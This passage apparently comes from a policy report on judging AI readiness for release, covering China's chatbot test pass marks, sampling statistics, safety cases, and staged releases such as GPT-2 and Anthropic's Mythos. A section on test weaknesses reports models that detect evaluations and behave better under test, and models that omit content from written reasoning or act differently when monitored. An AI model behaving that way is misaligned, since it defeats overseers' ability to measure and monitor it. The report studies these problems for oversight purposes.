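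Triggers based on field of use, like the EU's high-risk categories, can also cover too much or too little. A law that treated all facial recognition as high-risk, as the Blumenthal-Hawley framework seemed to, would cover the software that unlocks a phone for its owner. A law based on field of use could also miss Anthropic's Mythos, a general-purpose model that reportedly found thousands of security flaws in major operating systems in 2026, because the model was dangerous whether or not Anthropic sold it for policing, hiring or medicine.

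A rule that combines two triggers can burden fewer small companies or miss fewer powerful models, but not both. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers that pass both the compute line and the revenue line, so it burdens fewer small companies but misses more of the powerful models. The Blumenthal-Hawley framework would have required a license if either of its triggers applied, so it would have covered more small companies and more of the powerful models. The EU uses a lower compute line than most US bills and also lets officials designate smaller models individually. They could designate a model like R1 this way, but only after noticing what it could do, and by then anyone could have downloaded the weights.

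## Pass marks: how to tell whether a system is ready

None of the American licensing bills sets a score that a model must reach before release, but China has published such scores. A chatbot must give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample of test questions and refuse at least 95% of a second sample, made up of questions it is not supposed to answer. These are the clearest published pass marks for AI, and they are easy to apply, but it is less clear how well a passing score predicts the way the service will behave once the public is using it.

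### China's filing regime

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. If a service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", the provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. In practice, nearly every public chatbot falls into this category. The Measures exempt research and internal use, and ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape* notes that military and overseas uses also fall outside the filing system.

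The Measures do not describe this filing as permission, and scholars disagree about what it is. Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar, cites lawyers who say that many companies now merely register. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, says that regulators turned registration into something like licensing by withholding acceptance until a model satisfied them.

*SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a pseudonymous account by Bit Wise that draws on interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024, describes two parallel procedures. The older one, algorithm registration, is largely a formality. The second, for public-facing generative services, is harder and much closer to a license than to a registration. The company gives test accounts to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, so that officials can try the model before launch. Some lawyers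 said that the CAC had outsourced these tests, though nobody could say to whom. If the results are unsatisfactory, the company adjusts the model and tries again, so it can't really fail, but it may have to repeat the process for a long time.

The process typically takes two to five months, according to ChinaTalk. If a company skips it, the CAC could take its service down, and app stores are supposed to check before listing a service, according to the law-firm guide Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026*.

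By October 31, 2026, 1,245 services had completed the filing, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Another 955 applications that call a filed model had gone through a lighter local registration. Cui (2025) reported in China Daily that the number of filed services was 64 in December 2023 and 302 a year later. It reached 748 by the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The regime has not stopped Chinese companies from releasing models. But Bit Wise found that the government published only the successful filings, so outsiders can't calculate how many applicants it sends back.

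### What the Chinese test measures

The pass marks come from a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025. China's State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration issued it under a title that begins *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). The standard lists 31 risks. The provider writes a bank of questions that covers them, updates the bank at least once a month, and draws a random sample for each test.

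| What the test checks | Smallest allowed bank | Smallest allowed sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers free of all 31 risks | 2,000 questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 questions | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 questions | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |

The company runs the 1,000-question test twice, once with people judging the answers and once with software, and has to reach 90% both times. Press accounts such as Keegan's *Chinese AI chatbots reportedly must answer 2,000 questions, prove censorship compliance* give a figure of 2,000 questions, which matches the minimum size of the question bank. For training data, people check at least 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images, and at least 96% have to be acceptable.

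The standard is officially only recommended, and its detailed test methods are in an appendix "for reference". But *Boiling the Frog* (2026), a paper on the safety of AI agents, says providers must satisfy it. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the standard, questions how far officials can enforce the stricter parts when Chinese companies compete so hard and update their models so quickly. Several of those companies, including Baidu, Alibaba and DeepSeek, helped draft the standard.

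Eight of the 31 risks are violations of "socialist core values". They include promoting terrorism and violence, which most governments would object to, but also inciting people to overthrow the socialist system and "harming the national image". Nine concern discrimination. The rest cover commercial violations, harm to other people's rights or health, and poor accuracy in sensitive services such as medical information.

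A company could easily pass a refusal test by making its model decline anything political. The standard prevents this with the third test, which requires the model to answer questions about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects, while staying within the official limits.

The regulator's own checks also seem to be mainly about politics. In 2024 the Financial Times reported that the CAC was asking models long lists of questions, many about political sensitivities and President Xi Jinping (quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2*). Before the current standard, companies had to submit 5,000 to 10,000 questions that their model would decline to answer, about half of them on ideology and criticism of the Communist Party, according to a Wall Street Journal report in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC*.

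The resulting models behave as the government wants. *Controlling information in the age of AI*, a study of three Chinese chatbots, asked each the same sensitive questions and found that all three kept strictly to the official narrative. A high score therefore partly measures obedience to the government, and a chatbot can get one by repeating a false account of a historical event.

The 90% mark is also an average over all 31 risks. The standard requires only 20 questions about endangering someone's physical or mental health. That is 1% of a 2,000-question bank, so a chatbot that answered every one dangerously would lose about one percentage point. It could fail completely on ten risks with 20 questions each and still score around 90%.

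Nothing on the list specifically concerns a model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon or break into computers. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) suggests that the government could extend the regime to more severe threats, since it already requires assessment before release. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says the regime doesn't cover agents, but *Boiling the Frog* reports that China is developing a mandatory security standard for them.

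### What a sample of 1,000 questions can prove

Suppose a model gives 900 acceptable answers to 1,000 questions drawn at random. The standard error of its score, which measures the luck of the draw, is

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0095, or about 0.95 percentage points.

The usual 95% range extends about two standard errors either way, so the model's true rate on questions of this kind is probably between 88% and 92%. A model whose true rate is exactly 90% would pass about half the time, and one at 88% about 3% of the time. To be 95% confident that the true rate was at least 90%, a regulator would have to require about 916 acceptable answers instead of 900. The refusal test is less precise because it uses only 300 questions, which gives a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points at a score of 95%.

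This is good enough for ordinary quality control, but much less useful when a single failure could be very serious and testers need to know whether failures are rare enough. If each trial fails with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*. So after *n* trials without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

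A system that answers a thousand questions perfectly could still have a failure rate of 0.3%. To show that a system meets the aviation limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours, a tester would need about three billion hours without a failure.

One failure during the test raises the bound from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so the tester needs over 50% more trials to support the same claim. If the people or software judging the answers miss half of the bad ones, the bound for a test with no recorded failures doubles to 6/*n*. Rewording the same 50 questions 1,000 times doesn't produce 1,000 independent trials.

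### When real use differs from the test

All of these margins are valid only if the test questions resemble the ones users will ask. The Chinese questions don't, because providers write them to provoke bad answers. Most people ask a chatbot for recipes or help with an email, so the share of bad answers in ordinary use may be far below 10%. It may be far above 10% for someone who repeatedly rewords a forbidden request.

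A larger sample doesn't help with this. Suppose a chatbot gives bad answers in 1% of short exchanges and 20% of long conversations, and that long conversations make up a tenth of real use. Its overall failure rate is then

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%.

A test that used only short exchanges would put the rate at about 1%. Asking a million questions would make that wrong figure more precise without correcting it. The UK government gave a warning that applies here when it published the 2025 results of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. It said the results came from "controlled tests, not real-world use" (*Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, 2025).

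The developer can also widen the gap unintentionally. The Chinese standard suggests that providers use a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then test it again. This is a sensible way to fix faults, but if the final test uses similar questions, the score will rise faster than the model's behavior elsewhere improves. A score also applies only to the version tested. The standard asks companies to repeat their own assessment after an important update, but ChinaTalk notes that the public registry generally doesn't show version updates.

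### Readiness levels and graded states

Engineers often describe readiness by stage of development rather than by a score. NASA developed technology readiness levels in the 1970s to judge whether a new component was mature enough for a space mission, and the US Defense Department later adopted them. Level 1 means researchers have observed the basic principles, level 7 means a prototype has worked in its operational environment, and level 9 means the finished system has worked in actual use.

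The levels record how far testing has gone, so they suit a valve or an antenna better than a neural network. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* points out that a target-recognition system could reach level 7 in a desert trial and fail in the jungle. Alexander Lavin and colleagues adapted the scale to machine learning in 2022. Their version has ten levels, a review at each, and a formal way to send a project back to an earlier level when later work exposes a problem with the data or the model. This is an improvement, since machine learning projects usually have to revisit earlier stages, but reviewers still have to decide what result is good enough at each level.

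*Rethinking Technological Readiness* proposes five gates for military AI: alignment with the commander's intent, justified confidence in performance, governance, data and the readiness of the people who will use it. A system must reach a minimum on each, so excellent accuracy can't make up for untrained operators. China's averaged score lacks this protection. However, the paper sets no numerical minimums and treats what counts as "aligned enough" as partly a value judgment. It gives the example of a 5% error rate, which may or may not be tolerable depending on whether the system recommends an action or controls a weapon.

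*Operational AI Deployment Assurance* tries to turn several measurements into one of its graded states, which run from "deployable" to "blocked". It tests the idea on facial recognition. The system's score is a weighted average of four things:

- how far different measures of fairness agree,
- how similar the rates of false matches are across groups of people,
- how similar the rates of missed matches are,
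- how stable the fairness results remain when the operator slightly changes the cutoff for declaring a match.

The last item is a good idea, because a system that looks fair only at one exact cutoff is probably not ready. The weights are a weakness, because they come from the author's judgment about each field. Suppose a system scores 0.5 on missed matches, 0.7 on stability and 0.9 on each of the other two items. With equal weights, its total is 0.75. If missed matches count for 60% of the total, stability for 20% and the other two for 10% each, its total is 0.62. With a pass mark of 0.7, the police could use the system under the first set of weights but not under the second.

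### Capability thresholds in developers' own frameworks

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published safety frameworks with capability thresholds, such as being able to give serious help to someone making a biological weapon. A model that reaches a threshold needs stronger safeguards, and its readiness depends on whether those safeguards are good enough. Unlike with most tests, developers therefore have a reason to want a low score.

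Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 shows how hard it is to apply such a threshold. Anthropic had small groups draft plans for acquiring a biological weapon, some with the model's help and some with only the internet. Graders gave the internet-only plans an average score of 25% and the plans made with Opus 4 an average of 63%, about 2.5 times as high. Anthropic had judged that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the added risk acceptable and that a ratio of 5 would be a significant danger. But each average was uncertain by about 13 points, so the true ratio could easily have been above 2.8.

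The company couldn't rule out that the model had reached the threshold, so it released the model with the stronger safeguards. OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT Agent two months later. Both decisions were reasonable responses to an ambiguous result, but they depended more on the developer's judgment about what to do near the threshold than on its precise value.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It breaks a main claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each, so that a reviewer can see which assumption, if false, would defeat the argument. Britain required safety cases from offshore oil and gas operators after the explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The operator chooses the argument, and the regulator decides whether to accept it.

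One advantage of safety cases for AI is that nobody needs to find a single test that fits every model. The simplest argument, known as inability, is that the model can't do the dangerous thing even when skilled testers try hard to make it. Other arguments rely on safeguards that would contain a capable model, or on evidence that it will behave well. In a plan for safety cases that rely on monitoring a model's written reasoning, Schulz (2025) notes that inability arguments stop being sufficient as models approach dangerous capabilities.

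A safety case can also merely confirm what the people preparing it already believe. In 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, largely because those preparing it assumed that a plane with such a long record was safe anyway. An AI developer that badly wants to release a model would be at least as tempted to assume it is safe. Reviewers therefore need the time and access to look for evidence against the developer's argument.

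### What weakens the tests

All these methods depend on tests of the model, and recent work has found several ways the results can mislead. For example, models can often distinguish a test from ordinary use. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked models which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people.

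A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it otherwise would. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal patterns that Claude Sonnet 4.5 uses to represent being in a test, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. The size of this effect in other models is uncertain. To the extent that it exists, a measured failure rate describes how a model behaves when it detects a test, and the sampling formulas can't correct for that.

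Testers may also fail to draw out everything a model can do. Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it trained copies to do as well as possible on tests of biology and hacking, to estimate what other people might achieve by retraining them. This supports an inability argument much better than testing the finished product alone. The results are still only a lower bound on what the models can do, because someone may find a better method later.

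Benchmarks also become less useful over time. Once the best models answer nearly every question correctly, the remaining differences in their scores mostly reflect faults in the test. Aryo Gema and colleagues estimated that about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, contain errors, so scores above roughly 93% mean very little. A published benchmark can also end up in a model's training data.

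Repeated attempts can inflate a score even when the questions stay secret. Shivalika Singh and colleagues reported in 2025 that Meta had privately tried 27 versions of its models on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes, before releasing Llama 4. On a 1,000-question test with a 90% pass mark, a model whose true accuracy is 88% has a 3% chance of passing. If a developer tests 27 equally good versions, each on a fresh sample of questions, the chance that at least one passes is about 50%. A regulator can allow for this only if it knows about the failed attempts.

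Using new questions and keeping them secret helps with some of these problems. The 2026 US review uses a classified benchmark, which makes it hard for developers to train on the questions but also hard for outsiders to judge their quality.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a tester who reads it can sometimes see whether the model reached a good answer for a bad reason. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several properties that make this checking possible are weakening. According to the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), some are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

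One test measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing down any steps. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model solved problems that would take about six, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng), in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026). Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when researchers told them to, but they struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use. It also found that models sometimes behave differently when monitored.

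This is a problem for the kind of safety case that Schulz proposes, which requires evidence that a model lacks dangerous capabilities when it works without written reasoning, and that a monitor would detect the dangerous things it can do with written reasoning. The 40-minute result makes the first requirement harder to establish, although solving mathematics problems is not itself dangerous. The second depends on the written reasoning remaining informative. A developer could honestly make this argument about one model and find that it no longer holds for the next, even if both get the same score on every other test.

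### Where a number can track the harm

China's regulators use a precise threshold that probably measures what they care about most, because a person with the approved list can recognize a forbidden answer. India's short-lived rule against "unreliable" models addressed a real concern but was too vague for any company to tell whether it had complied.

For dangerous capabilities, a fixed number is more useful for stopping a release than for justifying one. If a model gives a tester a working attack on a hospital's computers, it clearly has that ability. If it doesn't produce one, it may lack the ability, the testers may have used the wrong method, or the model may have behaved differently under test. A law could therefore automatically block release after certain results and still require a wider argument, such as a safety case, from a developer whose model passes.

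Numerical pass marks work better for products with a known use, especially if each serious harm has its own. The hypothetical hospital assistant's dosing error affected one patient in 2,000, only among those with failing kidneys, and testers needed about 6,000 randomly chosen patients to catch it. If one patient in 20 has failing kidneys, the error affects one in 100 of that group, so testers who used only those patients' records would need about 300. But they would first have to suspect that the error was linked to kidney failure.

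## Release in stages

In a staged release, the developer opens access to successively larger groups, or publishes increasingly capable versions, and someone decides between stages whether to continue. The early stages provide some evidence of what millions of people will do with a model, which tests before release can't show, while limiting how many people a fault can affect. AI developers have mostly set their own stages, whereas a California regulator sets them for driverless cars.

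### GPT-2 in four sizes

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a given text for several paragraphs, but withheld the largest version because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. It published a version with 124 million weights that month, followed by versions with 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November.

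OpenAI's report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) describes the gaps between GPT-2 releases as time to analyze the risks and benefits of increasingly large models. OpenAI looked for signs of misuse and gave outside researchers early access to the larger models. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the largest 6.91. The small increase between the last two made OpenAI more willing to publish the largest model. But researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda, and OpenAI's own detector caught only about 95% of the largest model's text, which the company thought too low to rely on alone.

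By November OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", though it admitted that it could not know about every threat. This was weak evidence for publishing the last version, because each stage had tested a smaller model than the next and OpenAI itself expected misuse to become more likely as the text became more coherent. The company also had no firm rule for stopping. In August it had said that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could change its plans, but it did not say how much misuse that would take.

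Many researchers thought that OpenAI had exaggerated the danger. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent graduates of Brown University, trained their own copy of the largest version of GPT-2 with about $50,000 of cloud computing and published it in August, more than two months before OpenAI released its own. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual process but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". His institute had staged the release of its own language model, Grover. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, defended the staged release mainly as practice, saying the field would later need examples of how to handle high-stakes research.

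The critics were probably right about GPT-2 itself, since it never led to the mass of fake news that people feared. Clark's argument has held up better, because developers now face the same decision with models that can do much more damage.

### Between closed and open

Irene Solaiman, the first author of OpenAI's report, later ordered the release options from most closed to most open in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). The first is a fully closed model, which only the developer uses. Next come gradual release, a hosted website, access for other companies' software, and downloadable weights. The last is full publication of the model and its training materials. With each step, outsiders can examine more of the system and the developer has less control over it. Gradual release differs from the other options because it is a move along this range rather than a fixed position on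 it. Solaiman found no standard length for a stage, but thought that serious research on social effects usually takes weeks or months and sometimes years.

Toby Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022) argues for an option between withholding a model and releasing its weights. Under structured access, the developer keeps the weights on its own computers and lets people use the model through a controlled interface. The developer can then restrict what people do with the model, and users have a harder time copying or altering it. The developer can also give a hospital and an anonymous user different permissions, and tighten either set after discovering a problem.

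The same control lets the developer choose who can study its model. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) therefore proposed a neutral "staged release board" to decide who receives early access. Auditors would have less reason to fear losing access if they published unflattering results. No such board chose the early users in the most important staged release so far.

### Mythos goes to defenders first

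On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not release Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model, to the public. The model had found thousands of software flaws, including a 27-year-old one in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD. Under Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), eleven launch partners, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, would use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems. More than 40 other organizations that maintain important software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits, gave $4 million to open-source security groups, and promised a public report within 90 days.

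The reasoning was that attackers and defenders need the same skill, so defenders benefit from having it first. But Anthropic made wider release conditional on safeguards that could detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs, not on how many flaws had been repaired. It planned to try the safeguards first on a less capable model.

| Date in 2026 | Who could use a Mythos-class model | What Anthropic said about safeguards |
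|---|---|---|
| April 7 | About 50 organizations | It still had to develop them |
| June 2 | About 150 more, in over 15 countries | It knew of no developer that had strong enough ones |
| June 9 | The public, through Claude Fable 5, with Mythos 5 for selected partners | They were "robust enough for a general release" |
| October 6 | Also security professionals who qualify for one of three access tiers | Their strictness depends on the tier |

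The June 2 group included power, water and health care organizations. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Restricting access had been difficult even with the small first group. Fortune (2026) reported that unauthorized users had reached Mythos Preview soon after its launch, partly through a contractor. Anthropic later said it had cut off their access, according to Cal-CSIC's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a California security bulletin.

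Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. When separate AI systems, called classifiers, detect a Fable request about hacking, biology or chemistry, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Participants in a paid contest attacked the classifiers for over 1,000 hours and found no universal jailbreak, meaning a method that reliably defeats the safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first test.

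Anthropic must have done some of this testing before June 2, when *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) still described the safeguards as undeveloped, so the change of verdict a week later doesn't show that the company skipped the work. The change does show how little outsiders could learn from the stated condition, because Anthropic had not said beforehand how many hours of failed attacks would be enough, or whether partial progress by a government tester would delay the release.

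### What Project Glasswing found and fixed

Finding flaws went much faster than fixing them. Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in about six weeks. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

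Anthropic had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. Security firms, and Anthropic in a few cases, checked 1,752 of the findings that the model had rated high or critical. About 91% were real flaws, and 62% were confirmed as high or critical. But by May 22 the maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down. Many of the reports were recent, so the low number of patches is unsurprising.

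The share of reported flaws with known patches was still low in the autumn. By November 2, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws of all severities found by its Claude models and knew of patches for 629, or about 12%. Those patches protect only the people who install them. About 30,000 other candidate flaws had not been through outside review.

The security writer Bruce Schneier called the project "a fantastic PR move" and complained that Anthropic was withholding the details needed to check its claims (Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*). Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details of unpatched flaws, but this makes its totals hard to verify. Schneier also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, but he gave no data, and the UK institute had reported that Mythos was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated cyberattacks.

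Nearly five months after the launch, Garrity (2026) compared Anthropic's published records with each other in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. The dashboard listed 421 patched flaws, but the detailed ledger listed 202. Of the flaws that both Claude and a project's maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, but the comparison uses Anthropic's data.

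The restricted stage produced good evidence about how well Mythos finds flaws and how slowly people repair them. It could provide little evidence about whether the public version would be safe, because Anthropic had chosen partners who were unlikely to misuse the model. That evidence had to come from the hired attackers. Repairs were far from finished on June 9, so the public's protection depended mostly on the classifiers.

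### Checking the user instead of the model

OpenAI instead began by taking applications from users. Its *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes a pilot launched alongside its GPT-5.3-Codex model in February 2026. In April it added GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refuses fewer security requests from vetted users, and planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes this as a shift from restricting what models can do towards verifying who gets the most sensitive capabilities. OpenAI also gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to US and British government testers. It still limited some versions to small groups, and in May it offered GPT-5.5-Cyber only as a limited preview, according to its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026).

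An open application process helps independent researchers whom no company would think to invite. But an identity check is weak evidence of what an approved user will do, and a criminal could take over the account.

By October the two companies' methods had become much more alike. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), individuals with a government photo ID can apply for the lowest tier and usually get a decision within two days. The next tier is for organizations that look for weaknesses in systems by attacking them with permission, and it allows up to 75 users. The highest tier covers tests on systems such as power grids, allows up to 25 users, and involves a review with the US government. Every tier bans some activities, such as extortion, and Anthropic can withdraw access. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, the latest Mythos model is still limited to vetted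 organizations, while the public gets the Fable version.

These programs now serve more as a permanent way to sort users than as a series of stages. If the companies published how many approved accounts they later closed for misuse, outsiders could judge whether the sorting works.

### California's permits for driverless cars

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment to the public. A second agency, the Public Utilities Commission, decides whether a company may carry passengers and charge them. Companies have to report collisions to the DMV within 10 days. Companies that test also report their mileage and "disengagements" each year. A disengagement is an occasion when the automated system hands over control or a person takes over for safety. The public can read these reports.

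On August 10, 2023, the commission voted 3–1 to let Waymo and Cruise, a General Motors company, charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. The city's fire department had already logged 55 cases that year in which driverless cars got in the way of emergency crews. Most involved no collision, so the DMV's standard reports would have missed them. A week after the vote, a Cruise car collided with a fire truck, and the DMV got Cruise to halve its fleet.

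On October 2 a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. The DMV suspended Cruise's two driverless permits on October 24. It said the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented safety information by not disclosing the dragging. Cruise could still test with a safety driver, so the suspension sent it back a stage. Cruise never returned to driverless service, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024.

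Waymo kept its permits and continued collecting data. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at the company found that over 56.7 million driverless miles, its cars had 85% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had in the same areas. They have a stake in the result, but the crash reports are public and other researchers can repeat the comparison. Nothing comparable exists for language models, because outsiders rarely know how often people use a model for a given task or how often it goes wrong.

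Public data can still be unreliable, because a company can lower its disengagement rate by driving on easy roads, and companies differ in what they count. In April 2025 the DMV proposed requiring at least 50,000 test miles in each phase for ordinary cars. If a given fault never occurs in 50,000 miles, a regulator can be 95% confident that it happens less than once every 17,000 miles or so. A test of that length is useful for detecting faults such as blocking fire engines, but it is far shorter than the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated for deaths.

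### When a stage is evidence and when it is only delay

A stage produces evidence only if someone decides beforehand what to learn from it. Some stages have nothing to do with safety. Anthropic, for example, limited Fable 5 on its subscription plans because the company was short of computing capacity.

Suppose a developer wants to extend access to a model with strong hacking skills from 200 organizations to 20,000 verified individuals. A trial needs a narrower question than whether the model is safe, such as how often a verified user gets it to attack a system without permission. The developer could admit 1,000 randomly chosen applicants first, since the existing partners are probably more careful than the new users will be.

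A staged release needs a measure of how often the system carries out unauthorized attacks. If reviewers check 3,000 randomly chosen sessions and would recognize every such attack, finding none puts the rate below about 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence. A next stage of 20,000 people with ten sessions a week each would produce 200,000 sessions a week, which at that rate could include up to about 200 attacks. The size of the next stage should therefore determine how much evidence is required from the current one.

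The developer must set the stopping rule before seeing the results, as researchers do with the endpoints of a drug trial. The rule might be to pause after one confirmed attack, and to extend the stage if reviewers have checked too few sessions by the planned end date. Without a rule set in advance, a company under commercial pressure can call almost any result good enough. If a stage is meant to give defenders time, the rule should depend on the share of critical systems that have been patched, because a fixed number of days may pass with little repaired.

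Finally, the developer needs to be able and willing to narrow access again. Anthropic can evidently switch off a model on its own servers, since it suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June under a US export control order. A voluntary suspension is harder, because customers who have built products on the model will object.

### Why publishing the weights ends the sequence

Nobody can recall model weights once they are published, and the developer can't see how most people use them. Safeguards that run alongside the model, like Fable's classifiers, don't apply when someone runs the weights alone. OpenAI published weights at every stage of GPT-2's release, so it could delay the next version but not withdraw those it had already released. A developer that intends to publish weights can still release the model in stages through a hosted service first and publish the weights last.

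A leak can cut a staged release short. Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights, but someone leaked them after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*.

A stage can also stop being useful early if another developer releases a comparable model, as Gokaslan and Cohen did during the staged release of GPT-2. On June 2, Anthropic said it expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they could release them without safeguards against misuse. If that happened while Mythos was still restricted, attackers could get similar capabilities elsewhere, while the public would still lack access to Anthropic's model.

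## Whether overseers, standards and society are ready

A staged release tests an AI system on a growing number of people, but it may not reveal whether schools have specialists to act on the system's warnings, whether inspectors can enforce the law, or whether society can withstand wide use of a new capability. Some proposals make release depend on such conditions. A developer usually can't meet them alone, so any such rule also has to specify what happens while they are unmet.

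### Two projects that stalled in schools

*Beyond Model Readiness*, written at the Philippine education department's AI research center, describes two projects in a large public school system. One estimates young pupils' body measurements from ordinary photographs, so that staff can refer children who may have a health problem. The team had data and an early model within two months. Collecting data at more schools then took over six months, because each school had to be approved separately and the school calendar limited when the team could visit. About a dozen schools have used the system. The team decided against a faster rollout because its data covered too narrow a range of pupils.

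The other project analyzes recordings of children reading aloud for early signs of learning difficulties. It replaced a project that failed because the necessary data were not available. Before any wider use, internal reviewers wanted limits on who could see a child's risk score, a comparison with existing screening, a way to avoid stigmatizing labels, and a plan to keep the project going when the leadership changed.

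The paper derives its five dimensions from these obstacles.

| Dimension | What a reviewer checks | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Institutional and operational compatibility | Who can approve the system, and whether it fits the staff's work | Approval comes too late for the school year |
| Data ecosystem maturity | Whether the data represent the people affected, and who may share them | The system works only for the pupils in the first few schools |
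| Human oversight capacity | Whether qualified people can review and overrule the output | Staff approve everything without looking |
| Fiscal sustainability | Who pays for maintenance and retraining after the pilot | The system decays when the project money ends |
| Regulatory alignment readiness | The legal basis, consent, and a way to contest results | Officials have to suspend the system |

Some of these have to come before others. In the photograph project, the team needed a legal basis for sharing health-related data before it could collect a representative set. In the speech project, the consent and privacy rules determined which staff could see the scores and therefore act as reviewers.

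The paper sets no universal thresholds because two cases aren't enough to justify them, and because the same gap can matter more in one system than in another. Unlawful data sharing might stop a project, while a shortage of trained operators might only limit it to a pilot. This is reasonable, but the paper also calls each dimension "independently necessary", which seems to imply that strength on one can't make up for weakness on another, a question it otherwise declines to answer.

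Australia's Robodebt scheme suggests that a missing legal basis, at least, should always stop a system. The government spread welfare recipients' annual income evenly across the year, compared the result with what they had reported every two weeks, and automatically demanded repayment if the figures didn't match. The software used simple arithmetic, not AI, and did what its designers intended. But the law did not allow officials to establish a debt this way, which a test of the software's accuracy would not have revealed. In 2021 a federal judge found that the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people.

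Other thresholds are easier to set for one institution than for all of them. Suppose the hypothetical hospital assistant suggests 600 doses a night, and a careful check of each takes two minutes. The one pharmacist on duty can check at most 240 in an eight-hour shift, so the hospital is not ready to use the assistant at night, though it may be ready during the day. A law could require every hospital to do this calculation without setting a required number of pharmacists.

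Even if there are enough reviewers, they may still miss the errors. Ben Green, who studies government algorithms, examined 41 policies that rely on human oversight and concluded in 2022 that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies require. The hospital could test its staff by planting wrong doses in a simulated shift and counting how many the pharmacist catches.

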